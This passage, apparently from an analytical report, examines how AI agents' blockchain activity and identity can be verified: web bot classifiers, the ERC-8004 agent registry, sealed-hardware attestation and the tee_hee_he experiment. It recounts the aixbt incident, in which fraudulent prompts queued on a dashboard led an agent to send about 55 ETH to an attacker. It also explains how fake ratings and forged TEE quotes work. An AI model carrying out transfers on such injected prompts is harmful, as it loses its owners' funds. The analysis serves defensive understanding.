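Despite the perfect score, the test included only 30 people, so the true error rate for people could still be as high as about 10%, which would be a serious problem if agents were rare. All the agents had the same instructions and visited the same site, and the researchers did not test later versions or agents that tried to hide. The human visitors all used the researchers' own laptop, so the network signals may have partly identified the laptop. But when Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal a particular machine, the classifier that combined all the remaining features still made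 no errors.

Fayolle and Laperdrix (2026) support the main result in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They distinguished six agents from humans and from each other by combining network and browser signals. Some of the agents got past every anti-bot product tested, but measures meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

A classifier can sometimes identify the model as well. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 AI models as they looked up information on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A classifier could tell which model was in control from the actions and their timing, scoring up to 96% for the most distinctive model. The method assumed that the visitor was already known to be an agent, and its performance depended on the harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks and keystrokes. A classifier trained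 with one harness did little better than chance with another, though training on both recovered most of the performance.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried adding random delays between an agent's actions. The delays made the original classifier perform worse, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance. They could retrain it because they had run the agents themselves and knew which model had produced each session. Researchers who study blockchain addresses rarely have labels that reliable.

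Very short website visits are harder to classify. Researchers at Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that agents often paused for two to three seconds between mouse movements and then went straight to their target. The people their model mistook for agents had typically opened a page, clicked one link and left. Someone who makes a single swap from a new address leaves a similarly short record on the blockchain.

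### Why web evidence doesn't follow the address

Almost none of the information that these web studies used reaches the blockchain.

| Signal | Who can observe it | What the blockchain records |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection and browser headers | The website | Nothing |
| Mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling | The website | Nothing |
| Pauses between actions | The website, to the millisecond | The time of the block, if an action leads to a transaction |
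| Internet (IP) address | The website, or the node that first receives the transaction | Nothing |

Even the timing that the blockchain does record is coarse. Only blocks have timestamps, and Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the record doesn't show a pause of two or three seconds.

An agent may also never open a website. The contract that performs the 50-dollar swap accepts transactions from anyone, so software can send one directly to a node, and the exchange's website then has nothing to analyse. Another possible signal is the traffic between a user and an agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that this traffic often reveals which agent someone is using. But only someone who can watch that connection has this information, and it doesn't include a blockchain address.

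When an agent does use a website, the site still has to connect the visit to an address. A signed message from the visitor can do this for one session, but it is little evidence of who made the address's other transactions, which a person might have made from a phone. There may also be no link to find, because an agent might only compare prices on the site and leave its owner to trade elsewhere. A person who copies an agent's decision into a wallet by hand will look entirely human to the site.

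The site normally keeps the result of the check in its private records. It could publish a signed statement that an address belonged to a visitor who behaved like an agent, much as the project's server signs an approval for each buyer in the token sale described earlier. Others would have to trust that the site is honest and its classifier accurate, and the statement would go out of date as soon as someone else used the key.

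### Counting agents' share of activity

Despite these difficulties, some organisations publish figures for how much blockchain activity comes from AI agents. One appears in DWF Labs' *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026), an article about decentralised finance, or financial services that run on smart contracts. Its summary puts "agentic activity" at an estimated 19% of all blockchain activity, but further down, the 19% covers "automated and agentic activity", which includes ordinary bots.

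DWF Labs, a cryptocurrency trading and investment firm, doesn't explain in the article how the 19% estimate was made. It also doesn't list the blockchains covered or define "activity", which could mean transactions, money or addresses. According to the article, most agents are still being tested and work as analysts or assistants to people. If so, ordinary bots probably account for most of the 19%.

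The choice of unit can change the result enormously. In the Solana study, a single address sent 6.7 million transactions in a month, about 15% of the total for all 200 addresses. It was 0.5% of the addresses, and its share of the money traded could have been different again. Several published figures that might seem to describe the same thing therefore measure quite different ones:

| Figure | Measured in | What it covers |
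|---|---|---|
| 51%, from Niedermayer and colleagues | Addresses that sent transactions in two Ethereum blocks | Bots of all kinds |
| Over 250 million dollars a day, from Zheng and colleagues | Trading on Solana's decentralised exchanges in January 2026 | Trading bots |
| Over 76%, from DWF Labs | Value of transfers of stablecoins, tokens that track a currency such as the dollar | Bots |
| Over 19%, from DWF Labs | "Activity", with no unit given | Bots and AI agents together |

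None of these figures gives the share of AI agents alone. Running a classifier on every address and counting those it flags wouldn't give it either. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 20% of addresses when only 5% belonged to agents.

Someone who knew the classifier's error rates could correct for this by subtracting the false-flag rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-flag rate: (0.203 − 0.17) / (0.83 − 0.17) = 0.05. But the correction is very sensitive to the error rates. If the false-flag rate were 20%, the same 2,030 flags would imply that agents held about 0.5% of the addresses instead of 5%. Nobody has measured these error rates for AI agents on a blockchain.

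*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) instead starts from agents declared in a public registry. It counts the successful transactions that each entry's linked wallet sent between 1 January and 1 August 2026. If an entry has no linked wallet, the paper uses the owner's address, but does not treat this as evidence that the agent has its own wallet. This method avoids guessing from behaviour which addresses belong to agents, but it leaves out unregistered agents and may include trades that an owner made by hand.

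## The ERC-8004 registry of AI agents

The main public registry where people can declare their AI agents follows a standard called ERC-8004. (ERCs are Ethereum proposals about applications rather than changes to the network itself.) De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, according to RNWY, an identity service for agents, and was still a draft after that.

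ERC-8004 is meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire each other without any earlier relationship. It defines three smart contracts for each blockchain. The Identity Registry lists agents, the Reputation Registry collects ratings of them, and the Validation Registry records independent checks of their work.

### How an agent gets an entry

Suppose a small company runs an agent that sells weather forecasts for a few cents each. The company could register it like this:

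1. It writes a registration file with the agent's name, a description, an image and a list of services. Each service has an internet address where customers or their software can reach it. The company puts the file on a website, or stores the whole text on the blockchain.
2. From its own Ethereum address, it calls the Identity Registry's `register` function and supplies a link to the file. The registry creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to the company's address. The token follows ERC-721, the standard also used for digital art, so ordinary wallets and marketplaces can display and transfer it.
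3. The registry enters the company's address as the agent's payment wallet. To use a different wallet, the company submits the new address along with a signature made with that address's key.

The signature stops the company from attaching somebody else's wallet, such as a famous trader's, to its entry. Quicknode (2026), whose website displays ERC-8004 entries, describes this wallet as the address the agent signs and acts with, but the contract checks only that someone with the wallet's key agreed to the link. Having a separate wallet also lets the company lock away the key that controls the entry and give the running agent a less powerful one. Alchemy, which sells tools to blockchain developers, recommends this separation.

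Customers can then rate the agent in the Reputation Registry. To use the Validation Registry, the company would name a validator and give it a job's inputs and outputs, and the validator would respond with a number from 0 to 100. To check the work, the validator might rerun the job or verify either a mathematical proof of the computation or a statement from sealed hardware. Under a draft on Ethereum's standards website, the agent's owner chooses the validator, and no rule prevents the owner from choosing another of its own addresses.

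Few people seem to have used validation so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no Validation Registry in operation on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026. 0G's *ERC-8004*, a guide for developers on another blockchain, describes validation as optional and "still evolving".

### What an entry proves

An entry proves that someone with the key to an address made a declaration. If the payment wallet is a different address, someone with that wallet's key agreed to the link.

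The declaration may be false, because anyone can register a ten-line script, or a person who answers messages by hand, as an AI agent. According to the draft on Ethereum's website, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The draft's template for the registration file has no field for the operator's name or the AI model.

Some participants in the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for discussing such proposals, objected to these gaps. An AI developer pointed out that the agent's signature doesn't cover the model, although a different model can make the agent behave very differently. An operator can therefore replace the model without changing the entry. Another participant wanted a new type of transaction that would include a signed statement of who had authorised the agent and what it was allowed to do.

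An agent's web domain is often the best clue to who operates it. Every entry in the first draft of ERC-8004 included a domain, but the contract couldn't check who owned it. A participant in the forum thread noted that anyone could register a non-existent agent under the forum's own domain. De Rossi and colleagues left the check to users, because a smart contract cannot read a website without outside help.

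The live version has an optional check, mentioned in a guide to the standard by the wallet maker OneKey (2026). A domain's owner can confirm the link by publishing a file at a fixed location on the site. A customer who finds the file knows that whoever controls the site accepts the entry, and can often find out which company that is. But Xiong and colleagues could retrieve such a file for only 1.9% of agents on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain, the blockchain associated with the exchange Binance.

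The registry doesn't help identify humans, because registration is voluntary. An unlisted address may belong to a person, a script or an unregistered agent. A registered agent can also trade from an unlisted address. Even if the 50-dollar swap came from a registered agent's payment wallet, the owner might have made it by hand with the wallet's key.

### What happens when the token changes hands

The owner can sell the token or give it away. The entry keeps its number, its file and all its ratings, and the new owner can change the file. The registry clears the payment wallet so that customers don't keep paying the previous owner. The new owner then has to set a wallet with a new signature.

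Everything else, including the AI model, the server and the agent's other keys, stays with the seller unless the two sides arrange otherwise. A buyer could acquire the weather agent's entry, along with hundreds of good ratings, and connect it to completely different software. Customers who relied on those ratings would be judging the new operator by the old operator's work.

Transfers of the token are public but hard to interpret. RNWY's *Agent8* describes an entry on Base that collected about 1,200 reviews in two months, during which its ownership changed six times. If those changes were sales, the reviews could cover the work of seven operators. The blockchain record would be the same if one operator had moved the token among its own addresses, in which case nothing important would have changed.

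Control can also change without a transfer. ERC-8217, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, would tie an agent's entry to another token, such as a collectible character. Whoever bought the character would gain control of the entry, but the owner recorded in the ERC-8004 registry would stay the same. An owner could also give someone the private key, which leaves no trace.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's entries on different blockchains, would use a token that nobody can transfer. An owner couldn't sell the entry in the ordinary way, but could still sell the private key.

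### What the registrations contain

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations made on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch on each chain to 13 May 2026, and tried to retrieve each agent's file.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
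| Agents owned by the top 1% of owners' addresses | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

Only about 12,000 registrations, or 7% of the total, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers counted any service declared in a file and reported no test of whether it worked. The number of working agents among these entries could therefore be much lower.

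An agent's registration file can list services that don't work. In a rating on the Celo blockchain, an automated checker gave an agent called Parrot full marks for its registration file, partly because the file listed five services. The checker then flagged addresses in that list as dead, according to Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026).

The registry accepts entries with no link to a file, so people can reserve a number before the agent is ready. Few of them seem to add the link later. Owners did so for between 1% and 13% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, and most of them took less than a day. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total there. The largest batch contained 182 agents.

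Empty entries inflate the totals on Ethereum and Base. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% of agents had a valid file, but many of the files were nearly identical, so copies inflate the total there. Across the three blockchains, 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain, had the same description: "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The low share with any declared service makes it unlikely that these entries represent 49,187 working traders.

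The number of registrations has kept growing. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. This isn't directly comparable with the May total because it covers 13 more chains. It also counts registrations, so an agent registered on four chains counts four times.

### Registrants, owners and operators

Xiong and colleagues measured how concentrated ownership is with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every owner has the same number of agents and approaches 1 if one owner has nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain.

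These figures treat each address as a separate owner, so someone who registered a thousand agents would make ownership look concentrated if they used one address, but evenly spread if they used a thousand. The trading agents with the same description could belong to one operator with thousands of addresses, or to thousands of customers who used the same registration tool. The low Gini coefficient on BNB Smart Chain is consistent with both.

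High concentration can also be misleading. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 newly registered identities, about 14% of Base's total, and then transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Assuming that the first recipient of an identity also ran the agent would have credited one operator with nearly 7,000 agents. Counting the later owners as 6,909 separate operators might also be wrong.

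Other platforms keep the identities. Olas, which runs a marketplace for agents, held 605 identities in a shared contract, each linked to a different service. Brickken, which registers agents for its customers, is by default the recorded owner of the agents' identities until the customers ask to take ownership. The owner in the registry may therefore be a platform that neither chose the agent's model nor decides what the agent does.

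### The ban on rating one's own agent

Any address can rate any agent, with one exception. The Reputation Registry rejects ratings from the address that owns the agent's token and from addresses the owner has authorised to manage it. (ERC-721 calls the authorised addresses "operators", but they need not belong to the agent's operator in the sense used here.)

This rule is an operator-identity check, because its purpose is to stop people from praising their own agents. But the contract can only compare addresses. If the weather company owns its token through address A, the registry will reject a rating from A, but the company can create address B, send it a little ether for fees, and submit the same rating from there. Quicknode's tutorial on submitting feedback tells users who get the rejection message to "Connect a different wallet."

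The earlier draft on Ethereum's website required an agent's owner to sign a permission for each customer before that customer could leave a rating. This would have stopped strangers from posting bad reviews of an agent they had never used, but it also let the owner choose the reviewers. An owner could refuse permission to a dissatisfied customer and give it to address B. The draft conceded that Sybil attacks were still possible. The live version replaced the permission with the ban on self-rating.

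The live version doesn't require evidence that the reviewer used the agent. A rating consists of a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for an agent on Ethereum, dated the day after the registry opened, contains a score of 80 and general praise for how "they've standardized agent interactions", but doesn't mention any job the agent did.

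Such ratings are normal. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of them on BNB Smart Chain didn't refer to a payment or task. Some reviewers might have used the agents without saying so. But on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of USDC transfer used by x402, a common payment system for agents.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study of the registry on Ethereum, found that most feedback came from externally owned accounts (EOAs) and that agents rarely rated each other. Many of those EOAs could have belonged to bots, so researchers don't know how many of the reviewers were people.

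### What it costs to change a score

The registry can return the average of an agent's ratings. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a new rating v changes the mean to (nm + v) / (n + 1). The contract accepts any value between −10^38 and 10^38, so one rating can move the mean almost anywhere. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

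The range is wide because the designers wanted the same field to hold ratings, response times, revenue and other measures. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of them were revenue figures. A website that doesn't separate these measures could average an agent's revenue of $1,600 with ratings out of 100, which would distort the result even when nobody is cheating.

A website could guard against this by accepting only ratings between 0 and 100, but an operator could still raise a score easily. To lift the mean of n ratings from m to t, the operator needs n(t − m) / (100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up. Suppose the weather agent has four ratings with a mean of 80, and customers look for agents with a mean of at least 90. The company needs 4 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90), or four ratings of 100. It can send them all from address B, because the registry doesn't limit how often an address may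 rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

The median fee for a rating was 0.27 cents on Base, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. On Base, the company would pay about one cent for its four ratings, plus the small cost of funding address B. Counting only ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed just one more perfect rating to reach 90.

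Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with the payments agents had received. On Base, the median agent with at least one traceable payment had received 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This ratio doesn't measure the profit from faking reviews, because past payments don't show how much an attacker would gain from a better score. Still, a thief would have little reason to fake reviews for an agent with 70 cents in traceable income, though agents may have received other payments that the researchers couldn't trace.

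### Tracing reviewers through their first funder

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's address got its first money. A new address needs some of the blockchain's own currency for fees, and someone usually has to send it. They identified the first sender, then that sender's first sender, and so on. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also combined groups that shared an address across blockchains, and flagged reviewers with a shared source of funds.

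| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left if these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder is weak evidence that two addresses have the same operator. Exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary EOAs, so two strangers who withdrew ether from the same exchange could have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchange wallets. Platforms that give new users a little money for fees could also be the first funder of unrelated addresses.

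Ratings that mention a payment are another reason for caution. On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings with a declared payment came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues matched 669 payment references to actual payments, nearly all through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents, so at least 600 or so of the flagged ratings must refer to a real payment. Yet they take the large share from flagged reviewers as a sign that payment declarations are worthless, because the registry doesn't verify them.

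Some operators may have paid their own agents from a second address, or copied a reference from someone else's payment. Other reviewers may have been real customers who happened to share a funder. The funding records alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

The method also misses some Sybil identities, because an operator could fund each address from a different exchange or through a smart contract. On Base, one contract funded 80 addresses. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses sent no transactions after that. The same operator probably controls all 80, but the method excludes contract funders, so the 90.6% doesn't include these addresses unless something else linked them.

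The evidence that a group is coordinated is much stronger when its members also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. Of the group's ratings, 73% gave a score of exactly 70, and 6,295 were posted on the busiest day. The reviewers weren't 20 independent customers, though they might have belonged to an honest monitoring service.

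These groups link reviewers to each other, not to the owners of the agents they rated, so the figures don't show how often operators got around the ban on self-rating. They also don't show that most reviewers wanted to raise scores. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, perhaps because so many of those ratings were 70s.

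### Leaving the filtering to others

The designers expected people to manipulate ratings. The earlier draft says the registry contributes by making feedback public in a common format, and that other organisations should work out which reviewers to trust. CryptoSlate reports that the specification warns about Sybil attacks and requires anyone requesting an average rating to supply a list of reviewers to include. A marketplace could, for example, list only customers who had paid through its own system.

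This is a reasonable way to divide the work, since a marketplace may have information about its customers that no public contract could check. But someone still has to find out which addresses share an operator, and the registry offers little help with that. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for judging reviewers had not yet appeared. A project called Helixa already scores agents on Base, but its scores only protect people who use Helixa.

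Xiong and colleagues recommended several changes for the next version. The registry could use the median instead of the mean, limit how much each reviewer can affect the score, and require proof of a payment or completed task. It could also extend the ban on self-rating to every address that shares a source of funds with the agent's owner.

Using the median would stop a single extreme value from ruining a score. Requiring payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because an operator who pays its own agent gets most of the money back. The wider ban would catch address B if the company had funded it directly from A, but not if the money came from an exchange. It might also block honest customers who used the same exchange as the company.

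One proposed addition, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), defines checks of an agent's token, media, smart-contract code, web application and wallet. These checks could reveal security problems, but an agent might pass all of them while its operator remained unknown. Proof of personhood, which is evidence that each reviewer is a different human, would address the Sybil problem more directly, but it would exclude agents from reviewing other agents unless a person vouched for them.

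Reviewers may also want privacy, since competitors can see from a public rating which agents they hire. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a way to submit ratings that nobody can link to the reviewer's address, and it limits reuse of each credential. Nobody could then trace reviewers through their first funder, so keeping out Sybil identities would depend on the reuse limit, which would work only if one operator couldn't get many credentials.

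### Limiting the money at risk

People can also reduce the harm from a dishonest agent without learning who operates it. If a customer could lose only five cents on a bad weather forecast, it may not be worth checking the company or its reviews. The standard's designers similarly suggested that security should match the value at risk, with light checks for ordering a pizza and much stricter ones for a medical diagnosis.

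The Agent Commerce Protocol limits losses by holding the customer's payment in a smart contract. The contract pays the agent if the job succeeds and refunds the customer if it fails or takes too long. A third party may evaluate the work first, though the customer then has to trust the evaluator. The agent's operator can stay anonymous throughout.

Owners can also limit the risk from their own agents. Instead of giving an agent an unrestricted private key, an owner can let it spend up to a certain amount before a certain date. If the agent makes a mistake or someone takes control of it, the loss stays within that limit.

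A limit on each agent works badly when one operator can create many agents. If a lending service lets every new agent borrow 50 dollars without collateral, someone with a thousand addresses can borrow 50,000 dollars and never repay it. The service could cap its total lending to new agents, but the same operator could borrow it all and leave nothing for honest borrowers. Spending limits also don't help a project that wants to give each person one vote or one share of an airdrop.

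## Agents that hold their own keys in sealed hardware

An ERC-8004 entry can declare that an AI agent uses a certain address, but the owner may still have the private key and sign by hand. To rule that out, an operator has to show that no person can access the key. This is almost impossible on an ordinary computer, because whoever set up the agent could have copied the key, and nobody can prove that they have forgotten or deleted it. Some developers have therefore put the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is sealed hardware that they can't read themselves.

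A TEE is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs code and holds secrets the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine's software sees only scrambled data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, newer TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia are designed to protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software.

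### How remote attestation works

Outsiders can't see into a TEE either, so they need evidence of what it is running. Remote attestation provides this as a signed statement from the hardware, known as a quote. An agent with its own wallet could get one as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of its software and startup settings. A change to a single line of code would give a different hash.
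2. The agent's software generates a random private key inside the TEE and calculates the matching address.
3. The software puts the address in a part of the quote that applications can fill with whatever they like.
4. The hardware signs the quote, which then ties the hash to the address. The quote also shows whether the machine's firmware is up to date.
5. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's public key and that the firmware is a version known to be secure. The verifier then builds the agent's published source code and compares its hash with the one in the quote.

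A valid quote proves that the code with that hash supplied the address, but not that the code generated the key inside the TEE or kept it there. To check that, the verifier has to read the code, because a program that imported its developer's old key, or let several people take turns using it, could also get a valid quote.

If the code never releases the key, one attestation quote is enough for all later transactions, because any valid signature from the address must have come from that program.

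### The tee_hee_he experiment

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, tried this with an agent called tee_hee_he. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*. The agent had an Ethereum wallet and posted on Twitter (now X) every 30 minutes.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* says the developers wanted to rule out a hidden human. Another Twitter account, truth_terminal, published an AI's writing, but a person had to copy each post to Twitter. Followers could not check whether that person had changed or invented any of the posts.

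The wallet was the easy part. The sealed software generated the private key and never passed it to an outside service. The Twitter account was harder, because people had set it up and knew its password. The developers also gave the software the password to an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no means of recovery. The software then shut the developers out:

1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it had generated.
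2. It logged in to Twitter through a browser inside the TEE, set a new password there too, and linked the Twitter account to the email account.
3. It removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all existing sessions, since a developer could have used any of these to get back in.

The software obtained its quote right after the password reset and included the Twitter username in it. The published code would produce such a quote only at that point, so a quote with the username was evidence that the takeover had happened. The virtual machine had no remote login, and an administrator could only stop it.

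| Part of the agent | Where it was | Who could still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum private key | Inside the TEE | Nobody, if the hardware and code worked as intended |
| Memory, and the program that ran the agent | Inside the TEE | Nobody directly, though the developers could switch off the machine |
| Twitter and email passwords | Inside the TEE for seven days | Twitter and Cock.li, which ran the accounts |
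| AI model | Outside, reached through OpenRouter | OpenRouter, and whoever ran the model |

Nous Research acknowledged that the experiment relied on the honesty of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models. Someone at OpenRouter could have written the agent's posts by hand without changing the quote, so the quote did not prove that a model wrote them.

The sealing was also temporary. After seven days, the software would print the account's credentials in a log so that an administrator could recover the account or give it to another agent. The developers announced this in advance, and anyone who read the code could have found it. But the quote's signature would still be valid afterward, so someone who checked only the signature and the hash wouldn't know that people could log in again. Nous Research doesn't say whether the log would include the wallet's private key.

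Checking the hash also took some effort. The post directs readers to the source code and the expected measurement, but has "TODO" in place of links to the packaged software and the virtual machine image.

### What a sealed key leaves open

A person can still control an agent that has this kind of attestation, although Nous Research calls an agent without it "just a sophisticated puppet". If an agent in a TEE makes the 50-dollar swap, its attestation quote narrows the possible signers to one program, which none of the earlier checks could do, but a person may still have chosen the swap.

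A person could have written the transaction into the agent's prompt. If the prompt is part of the software image, the hash covers it and anyone can read the published version. But a prompt such as "swap 50 USDC for ether on Friday" leaves the model nothing to decide, and the hardware's attestation quote doesn't show who wrote the prompt.

A person could also steer the agent through its inputs. If the agent buys whatever one Twitter account recommends, the owner of that account controls the agent's trades without having its key. The attestation quote can prove that the agent reads the account, but not who runs the account or whether its posts are honest.

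Updates are a further problem. If the sealed software downloads its prompts from a server each morning, whoever runs the server can change the agent's behaviour without changing the hash. If the software can't download anything like this, each new version will have a new hash, and the old version has to pass the key to it. Someone has to approve that handover, and a developer who can do so alone could approve a version that reveals the key.

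A quote isn't evidence that the code uses AI, either. The script that buys ether every Monday could run in a TEE and get a quote as good as tee_hee_he's. A verifier has to read the code to learn whether it uses an AI model, though a validator in ERC-8004's Validation Registry could do this for customers.

### How aixbt lost its ether

An attacker can take an agent's money without obtaining its key. This appears to have happened in March 2025 to aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. Aixbt also built model portfolios using a wallet that its team called a simulation wallet, but that held real ether.

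On 18 March the agent sent an attacker about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had gained access to the agent's dashboard but that its core systems were unaffected. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at 55.5 ETH, or about $106,200, and says the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts.

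The Block also suggested the attacker might have coaxed the agent with social media posts, and it didn't rule out a scam. Nobody had published a detailed technical explanation by then. The maintainer was in the best position to know what happened, but also had a reason to play down the damage.

If the maintainer's account is right, the agent's own software signed the transfer. Putting the key in a TEE wouldn't have prevented the theft if the sealed software had still accepted prompts from the dashboard.

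The developers of tee_hee_he avoided this risk by leaving out such a dashboard, but they also gave up a way to respond to problems. After the theft, aixbt's team paused the dashboard and moved the agent's keys. During the seven days, tee_hee_he's developers could only have switched off the machine. If the wallet's key existed nowhere else, that could have made any money in the wallet unrecoverable.

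### Tying the model to the key

The tee_hee_he developers sealed the key but took the model from an outside service. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent on Solana's devnet, a test network whose currency has no value. The agent's private key isn't sealed, but its software calculates its neural network from that key. The operator therefore can't substitute another network and keep the same identity, which an ERC-8004 entry would allow.

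The network is tiny. It has 5 inputs, 16 internal values and 5 outputs, which require 80 + 256 + 80 = 416 weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds to its inputs. A function called HKDF stretches the 32-byte private key into 1,664 bytes, or four for each weight:

W = HKDF(private key, fixed label)

The same private key always produces the same weights, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the weights. To register the agent, its software publishes a hash of the weights and a zero-knowledge proof that the agent's public key and weights came from the same private key. The proof shows this without revealing the private data behind it.

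Every time the network takes a step, the software submits another proof and a signature. A program on the blockchain accepts the step only if it meets four conditions:

- The weights have the hash recorded at registration.
- The step begins from the state in which the previous one ended.
- The network's calculation is correct.
- The signature matches the agent's public key.

Suzuki's agent took 166 steps in 2.36 days. The blockchain program rejected none of them, although the software on the host computer had to restart twice. In a separate timing test, each proof took an average of 39 seconds on a graphics card. Suzuki also staged several attacks, and the program rejected a step with substituted weights, a replay of an old step and a signature from the wrong key.

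An impostor with a perfect copy of the weights would fail without the private key, but a copy of the agent that includes the key passes every check. In Suzuki's tests, two agents with different keys behaved differently, while two with the same key behaved identically throughout. If both copies submit the next step, the program accepts the one that arrives first and rejects the other. The agent has a single history in that program, but observers can't tell which copy wrote which part.

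If a key is stolen, the thief can act as the agent, and the owner can only abandon the identity and register a new one. The owner or a thief could also register the same key with another program or blockchain and start a separate history there, although anyone could see that both histories used the same key.

Suzuki kept the private key unencrypted on one computer, so the operator could copy it or stop the agent at any time. The operator could also choose the agent's inputs. A later version accepted only inputs signed by a registered data source, but the operator held that source's key too. Suzuki acknowledges that the record doesn't identify a human operator.

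The remedies Suzuki suggests include keeping the key in a TEE and splitting it among several computers so that none ever has all of it. Nous Research had claimed that only TEEs could give an agent exclusive ownership of its accounts. Splitting the key would avoid dependence on one hardware maker, but the people running the computers could combine their shares, so outsiders would have to trust them not to.

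The method is far from working for the AI agents people use. Suzuki's weights are effectively random, and ordinary training would break their link to the key. A language model gets its abilities from training, so an operator can't derive a useful model from a private key. For agents that rely on an outside model, Suzuki instead proposes a signed record of their prompts and memory, and leaves the design to later work.

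### Forged attestations

A quote is useful only if nobody can sign a false one. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server sign false quotes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the processor and the memory and records what passes between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

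The traffic the researchers recorded was encrypted, but the same data always produced the same scrambled text. They used these repetitions to recover the secret key that authenticates an Intel machine's quotes. The machine was up to date and had Intel's fully trusted status.

Someone with that key can sign a quote for any code on any computer. A dishonest operator could generate an ordinary private key on a laptop, then forge a quote containing its address and the hash of a respectable agent's software. The quote would pass every check a verifier normally makes, even though the operator was signing transactions by hand. Chuang and colleagues report that they could break the guarantees of all applications that rely on Dstack, the framework that tee_hee_he used.

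An operator might also read the wallet key of a real agent. On AMD hardware, the researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. The keys were for ECDSA, the signature method Ethereum accounts use.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider already trusts the provider to guard the building. But the person with physical access to an agent's server may be its operator, whom the attestation should exclude. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, because it doesn't design this TEE to withstand physical attacks. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, and indicated to the researchers that an update couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

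In response, some blockchain projects are introducing checks that a machine is in a secure data centre, or lists of individual processors whose quotes they will accept. These measures make a forged quote much less useful, but a verifier then has to trust the data centre's staff or whoever maintains the list. They also exclude anyone who runs an agent on a machine at home.

### Why most agents won't offer this proof

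Even a perfect TEE would help only when the operator wanted to prove something. Operators who want strangers to trust an agent with money have the strongest reason to do so. Phala, the company behind Dstack, promotes such agents as "unruggable", meaning their developers can't steal the funds.

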